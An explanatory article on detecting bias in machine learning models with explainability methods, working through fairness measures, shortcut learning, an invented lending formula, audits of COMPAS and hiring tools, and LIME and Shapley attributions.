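# Using explainability methods to detect bias in machine learning models

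## Bias in a model and the tools that explain it

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rule from past cases. To predict repayment, a bank collects the records of earlier borrowers and gives each a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure then searches for a rule that links the borrowers' details to the labels. The rule is sometimes a short formula, but often it is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. Explainability methods are techniques for finding out what such a model's output depends on. Models now help to decide who gets bail, credit or a job interview, so one important use of these methods is to look for bias.

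Bias has two senses in this work. In law and ethics, a model is biased when its outputs or its reasoning systematically disadvantage a group of people. Engineers also call a model biased when it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. A model can be biased in both senses or in only one. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them relies on a shortcut but does not disadvantage any group of people. A lender's model that uses only accurate income figures can disadvantage a group without relying on a shortcut.

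### A lending model

Consider an invented lender whose model is small enough to check by hand:

Score = 10 × income − 20 × district flag

Income is in tens of thousands. The flag is 1 for applicants from certain districts and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves every applicant who scores 40 or more, so an applicant needs an income of 40,000, or 60,000 if they come from a flagged district. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, and the model does not use group membership as an input.

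| | Mean income (tens of thousands) | Share from flagged districts | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 10% | 10 × 5 − 20 × 0.1 = 48 |
| Group 2 | 4.5 | 60% | 10 × 4.5 − 20 × 0.6 = 33 |

The mean scores differ by 15 points. This is a group gap, a difference between groups in average score, approval rate or error rate. The table does not include approval rates, which depend on how incomes are spread around each mean and how income and district are related.

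### Direct and indirect discrimination

Protected attributes are characteristics on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. For US lenders, they include race, color, sex, age and national origin, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of the attribute itself, for example by taking 20 points off every member of Group 2. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, can arise from a rule that never mentions the attribute. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes it as the result of lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

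The invented lender's formula contains no term for group, but district is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Six out of every seven flagged applicants belong to Group 2. Guessing "Group 2" for each flagged applicant and "Group 1" for the rest would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Real data contain many proxies. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) lists zip codes as proxies for race, personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore does little to prevent bias. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls that policy "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because the remaining features are often enough to predict the attribute.

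Proxies also make the two kinds of discrimination harder to tell apart. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) defines equal treatment as the absence of disparate treatment and holds that a model violates it if its internal logic depends on group membership "either directly or indirectly". By that definition, the district flag is a problem of treatment as well as outcome.

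The law on indirect discrimination in US lending is in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to stop the change. Some states, including California and New Jersey, keep strict rules of their own.

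### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many odd failures of neural networks as cases of shortcut learning, in which a model learns decision rules that do well on ordinary test data but fail when conditions change. One example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital while learning little about the disease.

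Ordinary testing misses this because developers split one body of data at random, so the test set contains the same tokens in the same proportions as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network passed a test with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to sort by location, while a person would have used shape, and no test with the original layout could have distinguished the two rules.

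*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on verbal instructions, expresses the idea in symbols. The robot's view X consists of the relevant part U and an irrelevant cue Z, and T is the task in the instruction. During training the task and the cue go together, so I(T; Z) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other. A sound policy chooses its action from U and T, while a shortcut policy uses U and Z and ignores the instruction. To tell the two apart, the researchers give the robot the instruction for one task alongside the cue that accompanied another in training, and count how often it attempts the task that matches the cue.

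A model does not always learn a shortcut from a misleading cue in its training data. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an AI agent trained on factual questions containing a planted search-related cue later made many needless searches when the cue appeared in maths problems. Code-related cues planted with the same imbalance in the maths half of the training data led to little or no needless use of code on factual questions. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for sound classifiers. Training with an irrelevant background sound generally made them perform worse when the sound was absent, but the pairing of dog and clock sounds gave no evidence of a shortcut. Confirming a shortcut suspected from the training data therefore requires examining the model.

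### Measuring fairness

Researchers have proposed many formal measures of unfair treatment of groups. In these measures, A is a person's group, Y is the label (1 if the person repays, 0 if not) and Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval). The bar in P( · | · ) means "given".

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Demographic parity is easy to check but also easy to abuse. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to meet its quota, then cites their poor results to justify excluding the group. Hardt and colleagues add that the same thing can happen without malice when a model has too little data on one group to tell good applicants from bad. They also object that if loan repayment rates differ between groups, demographic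 parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly.

Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who share the same actual outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in both groups (the true positive rate), and that applicants who would default also have the same chance of approval in both groups (the false positive rate). A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria. Equalized odds treats the recorded labels as true, so if the records understate how often one group repays, that error carries over into the measure.

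Individual fairness drops the comparison of groups and asks that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where x and y are now two people, M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and d is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. Everything turns on d. Take two applicants who each earn 50,000, one of them from a flagged district. They score 50 and 30, so the lender approves one and refuses the other, and D takes its largest value, 1. If district has no bearing on credit, d is 0 and the model has broken the rule. If district is a good reason to regard the two as wholly different risks, d is 1 and it has not. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding a suitable d is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want it public and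 open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator.

The measures also conflict with one another. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 50 of 100 in another, and that a lender approves 90% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each. Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the lender approves 76 people in the first group and 55 in the second. Approval also means something different in each group, since 95% of approved applicants repay in the first (72 of 76) and only 82% in the second (45 of 55). Ferrara credits Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova with proving that when the groups' underlying rates differ, no predictor can satisfy equalized odds and also give its predictions the same meaning in every group, except in very restrictive cases. Choosing a measure is therefore an ethical decision that collecting more data cannot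 settle.

### What a gap leaves open

A gap in outcomes between groups does not establish why the groups fare differently, as Hardt and colleagues prove with two imaginary lenders. The first lender's score adds together an applicant's financial record and a feature that only stands in for group, such as the languages spoken at home. The second lender scores applicants by their wealth, which alone determines their chance of repayment. Most people would call the first score profiling but would hesitate to say the same of the second.

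The construction gives score, group and outcome the same joint distribution at both lenders. Group A and outcome Y are each +1 or −1. The first lender's score is A + Y + noise, because the financial record equals the outcome plus bell-shaped noise with a spread of 1. Within each group, the scores therefore form two bell curves, one centred on A + 1 for those who repay and the other on A − 1 for those who do not. For the second lender, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same two curves within each group, and choose the link between wealth and repayment so that the outcomes match as well. Any test that uses only score, group and outcome, including demographic parity and equalized odds, gives the same result for both lenders.

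Conversely, a model with no gap in outcomes between groups may still treat them differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are alike except in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model weighs debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Ferrara makes the same point about whole populations, where a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel out in the totals.

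Explanation methods help because they examine what produces a model's outcomes. But Hardt and colleagues also found that their two lenders could not be told apart even with access to the features, if these were only columns of numbers. Someone has to know what a column means and how it came to be related to group and repayment. An explanation can show that the invented lender's score depends on district, but deciding whether a lender may lower an applicant's score because of their district takes judgment about lending and the district.

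### Families of explanation

Most explainability methods are post-hoc, which means they use a separate procedure to explain the output of a model that has already been trained. These explanations can be local, covering a single decision, or global, describing the model's general behaviour.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. The best-known version uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. The method measures each case against a reference population, and a different reference can change the numbers. Attribution can be used to split the lender's 15-point gap into the contributions of income and district.

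A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to a case that would change the model's decision, such as the extra income that would have turned a refusal into an approval. Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn against confusing it with counterfactual fairness, a causal standard under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

In images, sound and text, a single input such as a pixel means little by itself. Concept-based methods estimate how much the model relies on larger units that a person can name, such as a hospital's token or a ticking clock. Training-example attribution identifies the training examples that most influenced a given prediction, which is useful when the fault may lie in the training data.

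Some models, such as short formulas, small decision trees and brief lists of rules, need no separate explainer because people can read them directly. They may be less accurate when the patterns in the data are complex. The lender's formula is a useful example because it is one of these models, so anyone can compare what an explanation method reports about it with what it computes.

### The order of an investigation

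An investigator who suspects the lender first decides which applicants to compare, on which outcome, and how to guard against study bias. Study bias means errors of sampling, measurement or comparison that make a model look more or less biased than it is. The investigator then uses explanation methods to find the inputs, examples or internal features behind the suspicious scores, and traces these to their source. The source may be the training data or a person's choice, such as the decision to include a district flag in the formula. The explanations also need checking, because a post-hoc explanation can have low fidelity, meaning that it poorly matches what the model computes. The last step is to decide what the lender owes the applicants it refused and whether it should keep using the model.

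## Designing the study so that its errors are not blamed on the model

An auditor of the invented lender can bias the study through the sample of applicants, the record of outcomes or the method of comparison. In the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts and jails use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, other researchers found several such mistakes because they could recheck the public data.

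### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the exact formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, and searched public records for later arrests. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

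| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high scores among people who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low scores among people who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffenders among people with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates in the top two rows, which are worse for Black defendants. Northpointe answered with the bottom row. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), the company looked at how often each label was wrong. A medium or high score was wrong for 37% of the Black defendants who received one and 41% of the white defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar for the two groups.

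These figures are compatible. The two sides used fairness measures that conflict when groups have different underlying rates, and in this sample 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

ProPublica also made a causal claim, writing in its main article that its test had "isolated the effect of race". The test was a regression, a formula that estimates how the chance of a medium or high score changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. The factors were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure describes one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. The published coefficients put his chance of a medium or high score at about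 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

### Who is in the sample

Barenstein found an error in ProPublica's file by plotting defendants by the date of their score, separately for those who reoffended and those who did not. ProPublica's criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the later defendants who had not reoffended but mistakenly kept the 998 who had. Without those 998, the sample shrinks to 6,216 and the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

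The false positive rates did not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The overall false negative rate went from 37.4% to 37.3%. It changed so little because the 998 had nearly the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders, with 62% having medium or high scores compared with 63%. The measures Northpointe preferred changed more. Among people with medium or high scores, the share who reoffended fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widened the difference from 4 points to 6. Northpointe had used the same faulty file in its reply and had not noticed the error either.

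Lenders learn whether an applicant would repay only if they approve the loan, and a plot of dates won't show this sampling problem. Suppose the invented lender approves 40 of 100 applicants from Group 2, and 36 of them repay. Equal opportunity depends on the share of would-be repayers who are approved, but nobody knows how many of the 60 refused applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the lender approved 36 of 36 would-be repayers, or 100%. If all would have, it approved 36 of 96, or 38%. A study that leaves out refused applicants will report 100% for every group, regardless of the model's decisions.

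An auditor can report the whole range or look for the refused applicants' repayment records at other lenders. A better but more expensive check is for the lender to approve a few of them at random. If ten of the 60 received loans this way and five repaid, the best estimate would be that 30 of the 60 would have repaid, giving a true positive rate of 36 out of 66, or 55%. The COMPAS data has a related problem, since people in custody have little opportunity to reoffend. ProPublica left time in custody out of the follow-up when it compared how soon defendants reoffended.

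### How the outcome is measured

COMPAS is meant to predict new offences, but the records contain arrests. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and that a perfect model flags exactly those 40. Police catch 36 of the offenders in Group 1 but only 24 in Group 2. According to the records, Group 1 has 64 people who did not reoffend, of whom the model flagged 4, and Group 2 has 76, of whom it flagged 16. The measured false positive rates are 6% and 21%, although the model made no mistakes. Catching more of one group's offenders therefore makes the model look more lenient towards that group.

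Clerical errors can have similar effects. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. An error rate of that size could not produce a gap of more than 20 points by itself. But an auditor should still calculate the rate separately for each group, because errors that fall mostly on one group distort the comparison more than errors spread evenly.

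The best general check is to repeat the analysis with another reasonable definition of the outcome, such as charges or convictions, and with another cut-off for the score. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to receive a high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. The gap in false positives therefore does not depend on combining medium and high scores. Arrest records remain a weakness, because they are an imperfect measure of reoffending whether they are used to audit a model or to train it.

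### The assumed shape of a relationship

A regression can also find a group effect in a score that does not use group. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 40 points at age 20, 20 at age 30 and 10 at age 50. Half of Group 1 are 30 and half are 50, so their mean score is 15. Half of Group 2 are 20 and half are 30, so their mean score is 30. A standard regression with a straight line for age and a separate term for group estimates that the score falls by 0.8 points a year. The groups' mean ages are 15 years apart, so the regression attributes 12 points of the 15-point gap to age and the other 3 to membership of Group 2. Yet 30-year-olds score 20 in both groups, and the 3 points appear only because the regression fits a straight line to a curved relationship.

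*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that ProPublica's regression made this kind of mistake. The median age at scoring in Broward County was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so an error in how the regression handled age could easily look like an effect of race.

Northpointe's documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. If so, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. To test this, Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest scores at each age. These belonged mostly to people with no criminal history, for whom the subscales should add nothing, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. The edge was curved, and for the general reoffending score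 they estimate that each year takes off 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 points from 33 to 50, and 0.021 points after that.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age curve from every score and tried to predict what was left from criminal history, once with race and once without. They had no data on the subscales for education and work or for substance abuse, but reasoned that both were highly correlated with race, so race could partly stand in for them. Adding race reduced the typical error of their most accurate method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

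This conclusion needs several assumptions:

- At most ages, the data include someone who has the lowest possible value on every subscale and whose first arrest is the current one.
- The score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.
- Only the two age terms can be negative.
- For the people with the lowest scores, the subscale terms are zero and the term for age at first arrest is as low as it can be.

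Rudin and colleagues could check the first assumption against the criminal-history items they had, but they had none of the 22 items on education, work and substance abuse. They acknowledge that they cannot verify their hypotheses, because only the designers of COMPAS have the true formula.

They also wrongly describe ProPublica's regression as using a straight line for age. It sorted defendants into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. But bands can cause the same problem, because the regression treats everyone within a band as the same age. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, a 26-year-old scores 0.74 points higher than an otherwise identical 44-year-old, and both are in the middle band. If Black defendants in that band were younger on average, the estimated effect of race would include part of this age difference. An auditor can test for the problem by using a flexible curve for age,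 or a separate term for each year, and seeing whether the group effect shrinks.

### Missing variables and variables held constant

A missing input causes a similar error in a regression. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and ProPublica did not have the answers. If the answers affect the score and differ by race, the regression will attribute some of their effect to race. The number of inputs is also disputed. Rudin and colleagues count 137 variables, but COMPAS's developer, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another study, that most of these assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs.

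The direct remedy is to give auditors access to the model so they can change one input, keep the rest fixed and see how the score changes. If they found that the job question causes a gap, they could replace a vague claim about race with a specific one about that question, which people can discuss. COMPAS could still be biased, because the question could be a proxy for race.

Holding too much constant can hide a bias. The invented lender's score depends only on income and district, so two applicants who match on both always get the same score. An auditor who holds both constant will find no gap between the groups, even if the lender flagged the districts to keep Group 2 out. Holding district constant removes the route by which the model disadvantages that group. Before holding a variable constant, the auditor has to decide whether it is a legitimate reason for different treatment. The auditor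 would also be wise to report the gap both with and without that variable held constant.

ProPublica's regression held later reoffending constant. This makes sense as a fairness test because, like equalized odds, it compares people with the same actual outcome. But the regression cannot describe how COMPAS works, since nobody knew who would reoffend when the scores were calculated.

Rudin and colleagues show how much a finding of bias depends on whether age is a legitimate reason for a prediction. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. In their abstract, they call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large. Even so, a rule that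 uses only age produces a substantial gap in error rates.

ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates holds up in both reanalyses, but its claim to have isolated the effect of race does not, because the analysis treated age too coarsely and lacked inputs it needed. Rudin and colleagues did not establish that COMPAS is free of racial bias either, since their argument depends on a formula they had to guess. ProPublica's figures for the reoffending rate and the reliability of a high score both need Barenstein's correction. In general, simple counts within well-defined groups held up better than explanations of those counts.

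### The level of aggregation

Both groups at a lender can have the same overall approval rate even if one does worse on every type of loan:

| | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Large loans | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| All loans | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Group 2 does 10 points worse in each row, but more of its members apply for small loans, which are easier to get. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

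Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, report such a reversal in 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. They trained models to predict which applications lenders had declined, with the applicant's race as one of the inputs, and used Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, race came last of the seven inputs across all loans, with 3% of the total contribution. The researchers then split the applications at the median loan amount and trained a new forest on each half. Race contributed 1% for smaller loans, but for larger loans it came first, with 91%. In a logistic regression, a simpler model, race came first overall with 34%, and contributed 43% for larger loans and 13% for smaller ones.

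The study makes a good case for checking subgroups, but it is weaker evidence that race matters so much for large loans. The 3% and the 91% come from different models, so the difference may partly reflect the retraining. Shares of a total also do not show how large the total is or in which direction race pushed the prediction, and they depend on the reference population. The sample excludes anyone whom government-backed agencies had already turned away in a first round of approval.

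Giudici and Neelakantan also misread their significance test, which checks whether the ranking of inputs for small loans is correlated with the ranking for large loans. The test found no correlation in either type of model. They conclude that small and large loans differ significantly in the logistic regression but not in the random forest. The result supports neither conclusion, and with only six inputs to rank, the test had little power to detect a correlation. A better design would keep one trained model, calculate its attributions separately for small and large loans, and repeat this with different random samples of the data.

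Whether a hiring tool passes an audit can depend on how its results are aggregated. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a separate model for each position uses their play to determine whether to recommend them. US regulators test for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A shortfall counts only if it is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes.

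The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination require. After they corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants, respectively. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. A model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs can look balanced on average, as Bana explains in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

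Combining positions by occupation also hid the problem in every occupational group except architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms seems to call for audits that merge data from many employers, which would hide such differences.

About 60% of applicants gave no race, and Bommasani and colleagues could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so they expect that they undercounted the affected positions. They had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they cannot tell whether a fairer model could have served employers equally well. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. The games do not ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it.

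### Chance findings and the shuffled-group control

Testing each position separately can flag some unbiased positions by chance. Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 positions for Black applicants, and a test that wrongly flags 5% of unbiased positions would flag about 39 of them if none were biased. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank. The correction aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the flagged results, on average.

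The correction reduced the share of positions flagged for bias against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, or from 46 positions to about six. Without the correction, an audit would have reported bias against Hispanic applicants in dozens of positions, most of them without adequate evidence.

A shuffled-group control tests the procedure for false alarms. The auditor leaves every score and outcome in place but reassigns the group labels at random, then repeats the analysis. No real connection between group and score remains, so any gaps must come from chance or from the procedure. After many shuffles, the auditor can compare the real gap with the range of gaps that shuffling produced. For example, with three applicants in each group, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. If everyone in Group 1 outscores everyone in Group 2, random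 labels would produce that result 5% of the time, because only one of the 20 assignments puts the three highest scorers in Group 1.

The shuffling has to follow the design of the study. In the hiring data, an auditor would shuffle race only among applicants to the same position, so that each position keeps its own selection rate and mix of races, and then apply the four-fifths rule exactly as before. The rule compares each group with the one that had the highest selection rate, and with several groups, one will usually have the highest rate by chance. The shuffled analysis repeats this comparison, so it shows how many positions the rule flags by chance alone. For the mortgage study, the auditor would shuffle race within each loan size and retrain the random forests. If the shuffled race column often received a large share of the total contribution, the 91% would be much less impressive.

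Bommasani and colleagues used a related chance baseline to test whether the same people face rejection everywhere. They compared applicants who had applied to several positions with sets of randomly chosen applicants, one for each position. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than the baseline predicts. As a check, they ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, with no single vendor screening them all. The baseline fitted those results well, which suggests that the method does not always find more repeated rejection than chance would produce. The method cannot rule out that some applicants were poor candidates for all the jobs they sought.

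Shuffling cannot detect every study error. It would have missed the 998 extra reoffenders, because random race labels produce no racial gap whether or not those people are in the file. It would also miss the age problem, because shuffled labels are unrelated to age. To check for that problem, an auditor can keep the real ages and group labels but replace the scores with artificial ones that depend on age alone. If the regression still finds a group effect, as in the example where it found 3 points, the fault is in the study. This is the reverse of a planted-bias test, in which researchers build in a known bias to see whether a method finds it.

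### Separating study errors from model bias

| Symptom | Possible study error | Possible model bias | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score is right more often for one group | The file keeps reoffenders without full follow-up | The same score means a different risk in each group | Plot cases by date and outcome, apply one cut-off date to everyone and recalculate |
| Nearly all known repayers in both groups got loans | Repayment is known only for approved applicants | The model refuses many good applicants from one group | Calculate the possible range, then approve a random sample of refused applicants |
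| One group has more false positives | Records miss more of that group's offences | The model overstates that group's risk | Use a second source for the outcome and check records by hand in each group |
| A group effect remains after controlling for age | The regression assumes the wrong shape for age | The model uses group or a proxy | Fit a flexible age curve, then run the analysis on artificial scores that depend only on age |
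| A group effect remains after controlling for all available inputs | An important input is missing | The model uses group or a proxy | Obtain the full inputs, or change one input at a time and rerun the model |
| The gap disappears when district is held constant | The analysis has removed a proxy's effect | The model disadvantages the group through district | Report the gap with and without district, and decide whether district is a legitimate reason |
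| There is no gap overall | The analysis combines jobs or loans that need separate tests | The model disadvantages the group in some of them | Test each job or loan type separately |
| A few of many subgroups show a gap | The gaps are due to chance | The model disadvantages the group in those subgroups | Correct for the number of tests, shuffle group labels within each subgroup and retest on new cases |

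## Measuring which inputs drive a gap between groups

Once an investigator has good reason to think a gap is real, the next step is to divide it among the model's inputs. Feature attribution does this by estimating how much each input contributes to each applicant's score, then averaging those contributions within each group. The most common methods are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. The test case for all three is the invented lender's formula, 10 × income − 20 × district flag.

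For example, an applicant from Group 2 earns 50,000 and lives in a flagged district, so they score 30, which is 10 points too few for a loan.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its parts removed.
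2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the contributions.

The fitting step looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

f is the model, x is the original case and z is an altered copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each part the copy keeps and a 0 for each part removed. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The user limits how many parts g may include.

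In a text, removing a part means deleting a word. In a table of applicants, the simplest equivalent is to replace a value with its mean. Across both of the lender's groups, mean income is 4.75 (in tens of thousands) and the mean of the flag is 0.35, which gives four possible copies:

| Income | District flag | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (kept) | 1 (kept) | 30 |
| 5 (kept) | 0.35 (mean) | 43 |
| 4.75 (mean) | 1 (kept) | 27.5 |
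| 4.75 (mean) | 0.35 (mean) | 40.5 |

The formula 40.5 + 2.5 × (income kept) − 13 × (district kept) fits all four rows exactly. Keeping income adds 2.5 points, and keeping district subtracts 13.

LIME's linear formula only approximates a more complicated model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear formula, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits the altered copies of the case. LIME's explanations are also limited by the parts it divides the input into. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches of the picture will not reveal the rule.

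LIME can still expose faults that accuracy figures do not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

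### Shapley values

The lender's yes-or-no decision is harder to divide between income and the district flag than its score is. The applicant is refused, while someone who earns 70,000 in an unflagged district gets the loan. Either lowering that person's income to 50,000 or adding the flag leaves a score of 50, which is still enough. Making both changes produces a refusal, so whichever change comes second seems to cause all of it.

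The Shapley value averages over the possible orders. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each contributes −½ to the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

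Lundberg and Lee (2017) called their version of this method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME can lack the first property. If it weights the four versions of the loan decision equally, its best formula gives 1.25 − ½ − ½ = 0.25 for the refused applicant, but the model's output is 0. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's procedure but uses weights that force the formula to match the model at both the reference and the applicant.

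For a linear model with inputs treated as independent, the calculation becomes very short. Let input i have weight wᵢ, value xᵢ and reference mean μᵢ. Revealing it changes one term of the expected score from wᵢμᵢ to wᵢxᵢ, whatever else is already known. Every order gives the same change, and so does the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

For the applicant, income contributes 10 × (5 − 4.75) = 2.5 and district contributes −20 × (1 − 0.35) = −13, as with LIME. Adding these to the mean score of 40.5 gives 30. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the formula's constant term as the starting value, but this must be a slip, because the lender's formula has a constant of 0 and starting there would give −10.5.

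Exact Shapley values require much more computation as the number of inputs grows, because 20 inputs form more than a million sets. Software usually samples the sets or uses shortcuts designed for particular types of model, such as decision trees.

### Integrated gradients

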